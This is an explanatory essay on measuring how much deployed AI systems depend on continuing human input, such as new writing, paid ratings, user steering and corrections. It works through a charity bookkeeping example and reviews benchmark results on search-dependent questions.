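# How Much Deployed AI Depends on Continuing Human Input, and How to Measure It

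## What continuing human input is and how it reaches a working AI system

Continuing human input is human work or writing that keeps arriving after a developer has trained an AI model, or that the developer newly buys for the next model. Examples include a news article that a chatbot looks up, the hours a paid grader spends on a model's answers, and an instruction that an office worker types halfway through a task. All of these can add to a system's deployed capability, which is what the system achieves for its users in practice, with its tools and the people around it. This is broader than what a test of the model alone measures.

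The amount of this input matters for two reasons. People who supply input that a system needs can withhold it, which gives them some bargaining power over the company that runs the system. They are also present while the system works, so they have a chance to notice its errors.

### From raw text to a system in use

Most chatbots and coding tools are built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer first pretrains the model on a very large amount of text, including books, articles, forum posts and computer code. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After enough steps the weights hold much of what the text contained, including facts, grammar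 and methods of proof. Most of the human input at this stage comes from people who wrote for some other purpose. Developers also add synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model whose own abilities usually come from human text.

A pretrained model continues a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model towards answers that people rated higher. Developers can also have a model do the rating, which is called AI feedback. Where a program can check the outcome, such as whether code passes a test or a proof is valid, developers can instead train on the result of that check, which is called a verifiable reward. People contribute to this stage by rating answers, writing sample answers, and creating the tasks and checks.

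Writing a hard task with a dependable answer takes expert labour. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, built a set of 50 such problems to test AI models. He asked other physicists for unpublished results, because a model may have memorized anything discussed online. Each problem was about a day's work for a leading researcher, and contributors either gave up a possible publication or did a small research project. Some of the answers were still wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of the problems. When Raju's team showed it the human solutions to the rest, it found subtle errors in them, and the corrected count was 49 out of 50. Raju wanted the problems for testing, not training, but an expert who writes training tasks does much the same work and can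 make the same mistakes.

After training, the developer connects the model to other software. Retrieval means looking up documents to use while answering, for example by web search. It gives the system access to pages that people wrote after training ended. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps. For example, it might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Human input reaches an agent through the documents it opens and the person who gave it the task.

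How much that person contributes varies widely. Each correct answer in Raju's test took one human prompt and, on average, less than $3 of computing. But physicists had already turned the question into a well-defined calculation, and real research seldom starts with one. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a paper in mathematical physics, gives an unusually exact account of who did what. The mathematicians began in April 2025 and had their main ideas by February 2026, without using AI to generate them. They used ChatGPT and Claude to search the literature, proofread and adjust the wording. Near the end, they had two OpenAI models prove seven technical lemmas and propositions.

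That division of labour is not universal. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report on more than 1,800 scientists, found that 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, also reports that scientists stay involved after they delegate a task. But "involved" could mean anything from reading the result to redirecting the work every few minutes, so the finding does not show how much the scientists contribute.

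### Stored and continuing input

A model's weights do not change when it answers a question, or because of anything the people who wrote its training text do afterwards. Their writing and judgement have become stored human input, which nobody can now withdraw from the model. If a programmer deletes ten years of forum answers, that changes what a web search can find and what a developer can collect for the next model, but it does not remove what a model already on sale learned from them.

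Users draw on stored input all the time, mostly without knowing whose it is. The mathematicians above found conversations with ChatGPT about existing tools in differential geometry "extremely helpful" while working out their main ideas in 2025. Other geometers had developed those tools and had presumably written most of the material behind the model's answers about them.

A larger case followed in the same field, involving Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954 and describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists use the theory through well-tested approximations and simulations. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, explains that nobody had defined the full quantum theory by axioms and proved that the axioms make sense, and in that sense nobody had shown that the theory exists. Mathematical physicists had done this for simpler theories, and a few had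 made progress towards harder ones. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that a model had produced a proof for the Yang–Mills case. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross. On November 25, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the submission had passed their tests. They added that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". So the proof depends on work that people had done before the model began, and that they could no longer withhold once the model had learned it.

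Douglas and colleagues do not trace how the earlier work reached the model, and as 4gravitons notes, OpenAI has said little about how it got the result beyond a rough timeline. The model may have absorbed the older papers in training, which would make them stored input, or it may have looked some of them up during the run, in which case a publisher who blocked access could have affected the result. The same ambiguity arises whenever a system's output is found to draw on earlier human work, and the only way to resolve it is to run the system with retrieval switched off.

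The episode also required new human work. A computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, but people had to establish whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced. On November 3 Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the construction was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests. This work clarified for physicists what had been proved, without improving the proof itself. OpenAI had described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts would have to turn into understanding. The committee's work therefore counts as input if one is measuring what the system achieved for physicists, to which it added quite a lot, but not if one is measuring how well the model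 proves theorems.

### Four channels

Continuing input reaches a system by four routes, or channels.

- New writing is what people publish after the model's training text ends. A traveller asks a chatbot whether her train will run during tomorrow's strike, and the chatbot finds the notice that the rail company posted an hour ago.
- Paid training work is judgement that a developer buys for a model it is still training. A nurse, paid by the hour, reads two answers to a question about a child's fever and marks the safer one.
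- Steering is what people decide, correct or supply while an agent is working on their task. An agent that is booking a business trip stops to ask whether a cheaper flight that lands at midnight is acceptable, and the traveller says no.
- User corrections are the signs of error that people leave behind in ordinary use and that the developer puts to use later. A cook tells a chatbot that it has converted cups to grams wrongly and clicks the thumbs-down button, and the developer adds the exchange to its training material.

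The same remark can be both steering and a user correction. When the cook writes "that's wrong, a cup of flour is about 120 grams", the remark is steering insofar as it immediately fixes the recipe. It becomes a user correction only if the developer keeps it and uses it to change the product or train a model. A measurement that counts every such remark as both will overstate the total unless it tracks the two effects separately.

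A web search can return a page written this morning or a paper from 1975, and only the page is new writing. The paper's owner can still close off access to it, though, so a test that switches off web search altogether removes access to older work as well as the work of people who are writing now.

User corrections are the hardest channel to observe from outside, since only the developer knows which conversations it trains on. Policies differ even within one company's products. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* describes an OpenAI programme that offers up to 200,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on the data these researchers share, so their corrections may fix many calculations but never be used to train the next model.

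In other cases, users cannot find out whether their input affected a system. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a collaborator, Levent Alpöge, worked for about a year on equations of fluid flow with the help of AI agents, and put all their drafts into one of them, OpenAI's Codex. In September 2026, one day after the two had posted proofs for related equations, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which about ten thousand agents had produced in 88 hours. In an account quoted by Smithsonian magazine, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI employees whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says they told him that it did not look up user data, but when he asked again about training, he "did not get an answer". He adds that he does not know whether the company used the data, and that he is accusing nobody. According to *AI Agent Swarms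 as Researchers* (2026), OpenAI says that its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Outsiders cannot check either Buckmaster's concern or OpenAI's denial. Nor could a user find out whether a thumbs-down had ever changed anything.

### Three time horizons

The channels differ most in how soon anybody would notice if one stopped. One way to see this is to ask what would get worse within a day, within a year, and in the next model if one input stopped tonight. The question doesn't apply to stored input, because nobody can stop it.

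Over a day, the model and the world around it stay practically the same, so any loss comes from the missing input alone. Over a year, the weights stay the same, but laws, prices and software change, and the developer has time to adjust the instructions and tools around the model. For the next model, the developer starts training again with whatever human material it can then get. That model can easily arrive before the year is out, so the one-year question has to be about a single model that stays in service. In about May 2026, for example, a frontier model failed to solve the first problem Raju tried on one. In September he presented preliminary results in which leading models solved about 60% of the problems, and by the time his team had finished the full set, GPT-6 Astra could solve all but one.

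The table gives the expected direction of each effect, based on how these systems work. The sizes of the effects have to be measured.

| If this stopped | Within a day | Within a year, same model | In the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New writing | Answers about today's events fail or go stale | More and more questions concern things that neither the weights nor the web contain | Knowledge of the world ends at the date when the writing stopped |
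| Paid training work | No change | Little change, unless the developer had planned to update the model | Weaker training wherever AI feedback, synthetic data and verifiable rewards cannot fill the gap |
| Steering | Agents stall, guess or go wrong on tasks that need a decision | The same loss continues, and standing instructions go out of date | Fewer records of how people direct agents, if the developer trains on them |
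| User corrections | Almost no change | Faults that only users had noticed stay in the product | The developer trains with a poorer picture of what goes wrong in real use |

A system's measured dependence on human input can vary with the time horizon. If every paid rater stopped work tonight, users would notice nothing tomorrow, and a one-day test would find no dependence on the raters. Their absence could still affect the next model, unless the developer had found a substitute. Losing steering, by contrast, would immediately affect any task that needs a decision, while its effect on the next model would depend on whether the developer keeps the steering records. A figure for "dependence on human input" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it is reported with a channel and a time horizon.

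## Choosing a measure of dependence

Different formulas can give 3%, 29% or 43% for one person's input to the same job, even when the channel and the time horizon are fixed.

Suppose a small charity has an AI agent draw up its annual accounts from a year of receipts and bank statements. The job takes eight hours. The charity's bookkeeper spends 15 minutes of that time answering the agent's questions and correcting it, for example when it files a donation as a sale. An accountant then scores the accounts from 0 to 100. Call this score V. It depends on who took part:

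| Who took part | Score (V) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| The model alone | 40 |
| The bookkeeper alone, for 15 minutes | 10 |
| Both | 70 |

The bookkeeper provides input through the steering channel, and the time horizon is one day. The model's 40 points depend on stored human input, but nobody can withdraw that input, so it counts as part of the model's contribution.

### Share of time or cost

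The simplest measure is a share of what went into the job:

share of i = time or money spent on i / time or money spent on everything

The bookkeeper's share is 15 minutes out of 480, or 3%. Anyone with timesheets and invoices can calculate this, and it is the right figure for planning staff. At 15 minutes a job, one bookkeeper could in principle support 32 such agents in a working day, provided their questions don't all arrive at once.

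Her share of the time and her share of the cost can differ greatly, though. If she earns $60 an hour and the agent uses $5 of computing, she accounts for $15 of the $20 total, or 75%. If the price of computing halves, her share of the cost rises to 86%, although nobody has changed how they work.

The share of work done by AI is also a poor guide to what happens to workers. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can take on AI workers, and varies how strongly customers respond to lower prices. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case. But human unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points where customers responded weakly, and by 0.7 points or less where they responded strongly, because the stronger response allowed firms to grow.

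### Withdrawal effect

The withdrawal effect is the share of performance lost when one input is removed and everything else stays the same:

withdrawal effect of i = (V(all) − V(all without i)) / V(all)

For the bookkeeper, this is (70 − 40) / 70, or 43%. The charity loses this much if she is ill that day and nobody stands in for her. Fifteen minutes can matter this much because an early mistake, such as a wrong category, spoils every later total that depends on it. Of the four measures, this one is closest to a simple experiment that runs comparable jobs with and without the input and compares their scores.

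The model's withdrawal effect is (70 − 10) / 70, or 86%. The two withdrawal effects add up to 129% because they count some of the same points twice. The model alone achieves 40 points and the bookkeeper alone 10, so the other 20 of the 70 points require both, and removing either one loses them.

Withdrawal effects can also add up to far less than 100%. Suppose only two websites carry a notice about tomorrow's train strike. If one site blocks a chatbot, the chatbot can still find the notice on the other, so each site has a withdrawal effect of zero. If both block it, the chatbot can't find the notice at all. A company could therefore show each publisher that it doesn't need that publisher, even though it can't do without publishers as a group. Measuring a group's withdrawal effect requires removing the whole group at once.

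The percentage also depends on where the scale starts and on what the score is for. On a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25 points, a fall from 70 to 40 is a loss of 43% of the raw score but 67% of the points above the guessing score. If the charity's auditor rejects accounts that score below 60, losing the bookkeeper leaves the charity with no usable accounts. Reporting the scores along with the percentage is therefore safer.

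Finally, a test can remove the bookkeeper in several ways. An agent may stall if it is still waiting for a reply, but make a sensible guess if it knows nobody will answer. *MACIE* (2025), a method for tracing a group's results to the individual AI agents in it, has each absent agent follow a fixed baseline policy. A test of human input needs an equally explicit rule for what replaces the person, and whoever runs the test should publish it.

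### Average marginal contribution

Withdrawal effects don't necessarily add up to the total, so they can't be used to divide up the 70 points. The standard solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. An input's Shapley value is the average amount the score rises when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

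The bookkeeper raises the score from 0 to 10 if she comes first and from 40 to 70 if she comes second, so she adds an average of 20 points, or 29% of the total of 70. The model adds 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, for an average of 50, or 71%.

With more inputs it is easier to use the general formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is its size. The sign Σ means adding up the expression for every such group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is defined as 1. There are n! possible orders of the inputs. The members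 of S can come in |S|! orders, and the inputs after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S.

*MACIE* lists the four properties that make this division attractive. The values add up to the total, inputs that contribute equally get equal values, and an input that never adds anything gets zero. If a job has two separately scored parts, an input's value for the whole job is the sum of its values for the parts.

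Developers already use the method for AI systems. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides the value of a conversation among its individual utterances, which is close to what one would need for steering. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method to three AI agents that answer parts of a medical question, with a rubric score as V. In its first experiment, the parts are independent, so the agents cannot help or hinder one another. Each agent therefore adds the same number of points whether it joins first or last, and its Shapley value equals the points lost by removing it. By contrast, the gap between 29% and 43% in the charity's case comes entirely from the 20 points that need both inputs.

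The work grows quickly because each extra input doubles the number of groups to test. The model and all four channels of human input make 32 groups, and for some of them the developer would have to train a separate model. Other groups describe situations that could never arise, such as users clicking a thumbs-down button when there is no model.

The result depends on such hypothetical cases. The bookkeeper's 10 points assume that she works alone for only 15 minutes. With the full eight hours, she might score 65, which would raise her Shapley value to 47.5 points, or 68%, although the real job is unchanged. The result also depends on the list of inputs. Counting the model and the software around it as two inputs, each useless without the other, lowers her share from 29% to 24%. Her withdrawal effect is 43% in all these cases. The Shapley value is best seen as a convention for dividing a result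 among contributors who have agreed on the list, and it doesn't predict what happens when one of them leaves.

### Replacement cost

If the bookkeeper does leave, the charity will look for a substitute. Replacement cost is the price of the cheapest one that works:

replacement cost of i = lowest price of a substitute z for which V(all without i, plus z) ≥ V(all)

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper who has never seen the charity's books needs two hours to bring the score back to 70, at a cost of $120. Having a second model check the first costs $25 but only brings the score to 60, so the replacement cost is $120. That is eight times what the charity pays its own bookkeeper for the same result. The most the charity should pay to keep its own bookkeeper is $120 or the value of the missing 30 points, whichever is smaller.

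This makes replacement cost the most useful of the four measures for questions of bargaining power, but the figure goes out of date quickly. Once a better checking model can reach 70, the replacement cost drops to $25, even though the bookkeeper is as good as before. The cost of replacing one person is also a poor guide to the cost of replacing a whole profession, because if every bookkeeper in the country stopped work at once, no freelancer would be available at $60 an hour.

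A substitute may also restore the score without replacing everything the person did. If the accountant checks only the totals, a second model may replace the bookkeeper without lowering V. But the bookkeeper might have noticed a payment to a supplier that closed years ago, and after the replacement nobody who knows the charity looks at its payments.

### Complements and substitutes

As models improve, people's share of the working time tends to fall. That doesn't settle whether each remaining hour becomes more valuable or less. Economists study this with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution:

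Y = (Mʳ + Hʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is output, M is machine work and H is human hours. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, like a pilot and an aircraft, and substitutes if it is above 1, like two brands of printer paper. In the table, human work stays at one hour while machine work rises from 1 unit to 9, so people's share of the input falls from 50% to 10%. The last column shows people's share of income if each input earns what its last unit adds to output.

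| | Machine work | Output | What one more human hour adds, per hour | Human share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 90% |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 9 | 16 | 4 | 25% |

With complements, people supply a much smaller share of the input and earn a much larger share of the income. Output in this example cannot exceed 1, however much machine work is added, because the single hour of human work limits it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links" and use them to explain why automation may speed up economic growth only slowly. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income because it raises the value of the bottleneck tasks that remain.

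In the table, the value of a human hour doubles from 2 to 4 even when the inputs are substitutes, although the human share of income falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, show that when there are two inputs and doubling both doubles the output, more productive machines always raise what an extra hour of labour adds. The elasticity determines only whether labour's share of income rises or falls.

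One possibility is that machines take over some of the many tasks that make up production, as in the model that Acemoglu and Restrepo prefer. In that model, cheaper production raises the demand for labour, but displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, which lowers the value of an hour's work there. The second effect can be larger, especially when the new machine is what they call "so-so", meaning just good enough to adopt and hardly cheaper than the people it replaces.

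People and AI may also have to share a third input. If a laboratory has only one microscope, for example, the more samples an AI system examines with it, the less time a technician has to use it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy with labour, AI and physical capital. In this model, better AI raises the value of an hour of labour if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is below a threshold, and lowers it if the elasticity is above that threshold. Yango puts the threshold well above the usual estimates of the elasticity, but most of the evidence for those estimates comes from earlier kinds of automation.

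It is hard to tell from economic data which case holds. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily computing can replace human labour in AI research. If the machine input is the amount of computing, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. If it is the number of experiments that this computing allows on models close in size to the largest, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

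For a single product, one can test the question directly by running the same jobs with two generations of the model. Suppose next year's model scores 60 on the charity's accounts by itself. If it scores 95 with the bookkeeper's help, her 15 minutes now add 35 points instead of 30, so the better model has made her time more valuable. But her withdrawal effect has fallen from 43% to 37%, because the total score has grown faster than her contribution. If the joint score is only 72, she adds 12 points, and the model has taken over most of what she did. The tester has to leave room at the top of the scale, because when a model scores 97 alone, even an excellent bookkeeper can add no more than 3 points.

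### Scoring the human share of a text

Removing an input means running the job again. Several researchers have tried to avoid this by calculating the human contribution from a finished text, sometimes together with the prompt that produced it. The best-known formula comes from Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*:

human contribution = I(x; y) / I(y)

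Here x is what the person typed and y is the final text. I(y) measures how improbable the final text is under a language model that isn't given the prompt, and I(x; y) is how much that number falls when the model is given the prompt. If the number is 100 without the prompt and 40 with it, the person's contribution is 60%. Someone who pastes in a full draft for polishing scores high because the draft makes the final text easy to predict, while someone who types only a title scores low.

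Xie and colleagues tested the formula on scientific abstracts, news articles, patents and poems, and the scores fell as expected when the prompts supplied less information. Human judges compared 1,500 pairs of cases, and their choice of which showed more human contribution matched the scores 96% of the time. However, the researchers chose only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the close calls and made agreement easier.

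Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, point out a deeper problem with these tests. Prompts with more information always contained more real human work too, so the results could not show which of the two the formula measured. To separate these, they asked models to write news articles from a title and include eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". The codes add nothing to the article, but a model can easily copy them from the prompt and can hardly guess them without it. With one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same articles scored an average of 85% human when the evaluator saw the full prompt and 15% when it saw the prompt without the codes.

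This happens because the formula weights each part of a text by how surprising it is. Amin and colleagues give the example of an article with 400 units of surprise that scores 40%. Adding codes that carry another 100 units, and that the prompt predicts almost perfectly, raises the article's score to 51%. Scores for ordinary articles without planted codes would not swing as far as 85% and 15%, but names, figures and quotations have the same effect on a smaller scale.

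Another problem they describe would remain even with a better formula of this type. A person may have written a prompt or pasted it from another chatbot, and the record looks the same in both cases. Any method that uses only the prompt and the text must therefore be wrong by at least half of the contribution at stake in at least one of the two cases. Drafts, revision histories and authenticated logs would reduce this uncertainty.

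Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, base their measure on a baseball statistic that compares a player with the cheapest available replacement. The replacement here is an article that a model writes from the headline alone. They extract the facts from the real article, have the model write a new version from those facts, and measure how surprising that version is to a model that knows only the headline. Then they remove facts until the new version is no more surprising than the replacement article. The score is the share of facts removed. The median score was 0.7 for human-written news articles and 0 for articles by the model. Translating an article into German or Korean and back made little difference to its score, because the method never scores the original wording.

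This is a better baseline than Xie and colleagues' model with no prompt at all, since every user has to at least name a topic. But the scores of individual articles are unreliable. Removing the facts in a simple fixed order, instead of searching for the most surprising ones, gave a ranking that correlated only weakly with the original (about 0.27, where 1 means the same order). Invented facts would presumably also score well, because they are hard to guess. Sharma and colleagues advise against using the score as proof of authorship.

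*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations that led to a finished text, rather than the text itself. It used language models to trace who had introduced each requirement in 638 real exchanges with chatbots. People did 75–89% of the goal-shaping, and the chatbots did 96–99% of the execution. A single figure for the human share of these conversations could therefore be very low or very high, depending on how much weight goal-shaping gets relative to execution.

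None of these scores measures how the human input affected performance. When an agent asks whether a flight that lands at midnight is acceptable, and both answers are equally likely, the traveller's "no" carries only one bit of information, but the agent may need it to book the trip. Conversely, a long and highly original prompt can make an answer worse. Text-based scores can help show whose ideas a document contains, but they cannot replace a withdrawal test.

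### Matching the measure to the decision

A workable rule is to write down what would actually happen under each option, and then to choose the measure that calculates the difference.

| What has to be decided | Measure | The bookkeeper's figure |
|---|---|---|
| How many people to schedule for these jobs | Share of time | 3% |
| How to prepare for the input stopping with no substitute | Withdrawal effect | 43% |
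| How contributors should divide a fixed payment | Shapley value | 29% |
| How much to offer someone to stay | Replacement cost, up to the value of the loss | $120 |

Most misuse comes from taking a figure from the wrong row. A manager who sees that people account for 3% of the time may conclude that the job can do without them, and then lose 43% of the result. A union that cites the 43% as its members' fair share of the revenue is also misusing the figure, because by the same reasoning the model's owner could claim 86%, and the two shares would add up to more than the whole.

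Responsibility doesn't belong in the table. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on work shared between people and AI, argues that even a complete record of who contributed what cannot determine who should answer for a harmful decision. If the charity files false accounts, the bookkeeper's liability depends on her duties and on what she could have noticed, and neither the 3% nor the 43% figure helps determine it.

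When a decision is still open, it is best to publish the scores themselves, along with the time and money spent and a note on what happened when each input was absent. Readers can calculate the withdrawal effects and the Shapley values from the four scores in the charity's case, but they can't recover the scores from "29%" alone. For a complete product, the same record has to cover every channel, including combinations of channels that may depend on one another.

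## Measuring dependence on newly written human content at answer time

New writing is the easiest of the four channels to remove, because most systems reach it through a search tool that a tester can switch off. But switching off search also removes older pages, so a useful test has to separate the contributions of the model's training, older documents it can look up, and documents that appeared after its training.

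The method goes back to FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that Vu and colleagues released in 2023. The questions stay fixed while the answers change as the world changes. Testers can now extend the method by varying the age of the documents the model can search.

### How to run the test

1. Find the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. This can be surprisingly hard. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the developer's date and April 2024 as the model's own answer, while its own estimate shows breaks in February 2023 and December 2024. A margin of a month or two after the latest candidate is sensible.
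2. Collect questions whose answers changed after the cutoff, and record the old answer, the new answer and the date of the change. With the old answer on file, the tester can tell an outdated reply from an ordinary mistake.
3. Mix in similar questions whose answers stayed the same. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, matched athletes who had changed clubs with athletes who had not. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) uses 200 questions about facts in news articles from two days in November 2025, and 200 general questions on the same themes.
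4. Give the same model the same questions with search off, with search over an index frozen at several past dates, and with live search. An index is the stored collection of documents that a search tool looks through.
5. Plot accuracy against the age of the index, with separate lines for the changed and the stable questions.

The frozen indexes take the most work. The tester needs archived copies of pages, because a commercial search engine won't usually show what it would have returned on an earlier date, and filtering today's results by publication date doesn't exclude later edits. The search engine in *HoH* (2025), for example, holds current and past versions of each article. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the public web about once a month, can supply older versions of many other pages.

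Suppose a tester runs all this 12 months after a model's cutoff and gets these invented scores:

| What the model can search | Changed answers | Stable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 85% |
| Index frozen 12 months ago, at the cutoff | 22% | 92% |
| Index frozen 6 months ago | 55% | 92% |
| Index frozen 1 month ago | 82% | 92% |
| Live web | 90% | 92% |

On the changed questions, search adds 70 points to accuracy, 2 from pages that already existed at the cutoff and 68 from newer pages. On the stable questions, the whole gain of 7 points comes from old pages, which contain details that the model had not learned. Pages from the latest month add 8 points on the changed questions, which is roughly what users would lose on such questions if all new publishing had stopped a month ago. If accuracy on the stable questions fell when the live web replaced an old index, that would mean newer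 pages were misleading the model.

The shape of the curve also depends on when the facts changed. If half of them changed in June, accuracy will jump between the May index and the July one for any model. The tester should choose facts whose change dates are spread evenly or match the mix users ask about.

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, ran a version of this test on older models. They generated questions from each day's news between 2020 and 2024, and let the models search a news archive that ended at various dates. For events just after an archive's end date, accuracy was noticeably lower than with an archive that ran up to the day before the event. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with an archive older than its training text than with no archive. But these were forecasting questions, and the models never saw an article published after the event. The results therefore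 show the value of recent background, which is probably smaller than the value of a page that states the answer.

An outdated index can also be a fault in the product. *LENS* (2026) describes a test in which the document collection grew but the index was not updated. Two systems that relied on the index lost most of their ability to answer questions about the added documents. The scores of two others that searched the documents directly changed by less than 3 points. A company whose search tool relies on an outdated index could depend heavily on new writing and still fail to benefit from it.

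### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found

Most recent tests compare only search off with search on, rather than tracing the whole curve. Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, such as an athlete's club or a clause on a drug label. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model, answered 23.3% of open questions correctly without search and 93.5% with live search. The researchers also gave Luna and six open-weight model configurations a fixed set of ten search results per fact and asked them to judge whether claims were accurate. Search raised accuracy on these claims by 27 to 42 percentage points.

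These scores leave out questions that a model declined to answer, which hides part of the effect. With live search, Luna's accuracy on the claims it judged rose from 55.7% to 97.5%, so withdrawing search would lower its score by 43%. But the number of correct verdicts rose from 192 to 432, because Luna declined to judge many more claims when it couldn't search. Withdrawing search would therefore reduce correct verdicts by 56%. A user who needs an answer would probably prefer the second figure, while one who mainly fears wrong answers might prefer the first.

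*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested nine models on 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. Each model could search up to five times and open up to five pages. Without search, accuracy fell by 17 to 74.5 percentage points. A version of DeepSeek V3.2 fell the most, from 84.5% to 10%. Some correct answers without search were good guesses. For example, when asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several models correctly inferred that it was the CIA.

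*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) makes guessing much harder. Its 335 questions each depend on an obscure fact less than 90 days old. All 11 models scored below 2% without search and between 28% and 43.2% with it. People who could use only web search solved 31%.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined questions from three existing sets, including FreshQA. Search raised the scores of all 13 models they tested, by 2 to 31 points.

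Developers often demonstrate search on general academic exams, where it matters less. Zhang and colleagues quote scores showing that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 24.8% without search and 30.7% with it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Search raised the scores of five leading models by 1.5 to 5.2 points on another broad knowledge test, *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026).

| Questions | Model | Without search | With search | Withdrawal effect |
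|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts under 90 days old (*LiveBrowseComp*) | GPT-5.4 | under 2% | 43.2% | over 95% |
| Facts that changed after February 2026 (Walters and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3% | 93.5% | 75% |
| News from late 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 71% |
| Older sets on changing facts (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 31% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (quoted by Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 24.8% | 30.7% | 19% |

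GPT-5.4 appears twice, with withdrawal effects of over 95% and 31%. The search tools differed, but most of the gap comes from what the model could answer without them, so no single figure describes how much it depends on search.

The effect also depends on how well a system uses what it finds. GPT-5.2 scored 74% on the news questions with the researchers' search tool and 90% with OpenAI's own, which raises its withdrawal effect from 71% to 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 82% with the researchers' tool to 40% with its developer's. In another experiment, Walters and colleagues asked Google's gemma-4-31b about 50 athletes who had changed clubs. It endorsed the outdated club 14 times when it had to find the right page in a list of results, and never when the page was already in its prompt. Hu and colleagues likewise found that the leading systems failed more often at reasoning over conflicting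 pages than at finding the right one. As models get better at using what they find, their measured dependence on new writing could rise even if the writing stays the same.

### How the test goes wrong

If the answers to test questions have leaked into a model's training text, the model no longer needs to search for them, and the test understates its dependence. A high score without search on supposedly new questions is a sign of this. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could answer 74.3% of FreshQA without search, and 46.8% of its fast-changing questions. Some of this is ordinary knowledge of answers that change slowly, but FreshQA still no longer works as Vu and colleagues intended. Questions about famous events are also risky, because developers keep updating models after the main training run. It helps to plot the no-search score against the date of each event.

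**Choosing questions because they need search** exaggerates dependence, and a no-search score close to zero is a sign of this error. *LiveBrowseComp* leaves out well-known events on purpose. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) selects questions that are hard without search, partly because models have different cutoffs and no fixed set of facts is new to all of them. Both choices make sense for comparing search tools, but the resulting gap between scores with and without search is a poor measure of how much ordinary users depend on new content.

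The remedy is to weight the scores by how often users ask each kind of question. In the invented example above, live search scores 90% on changed answers and 92% on stable ones, while the index frozen at the cutoff scores 22% and 92%. If one user question in ten concerns a changed fact, the withdrawal effect of everything published since the cutoff is 7%. If half do, it is 37%.

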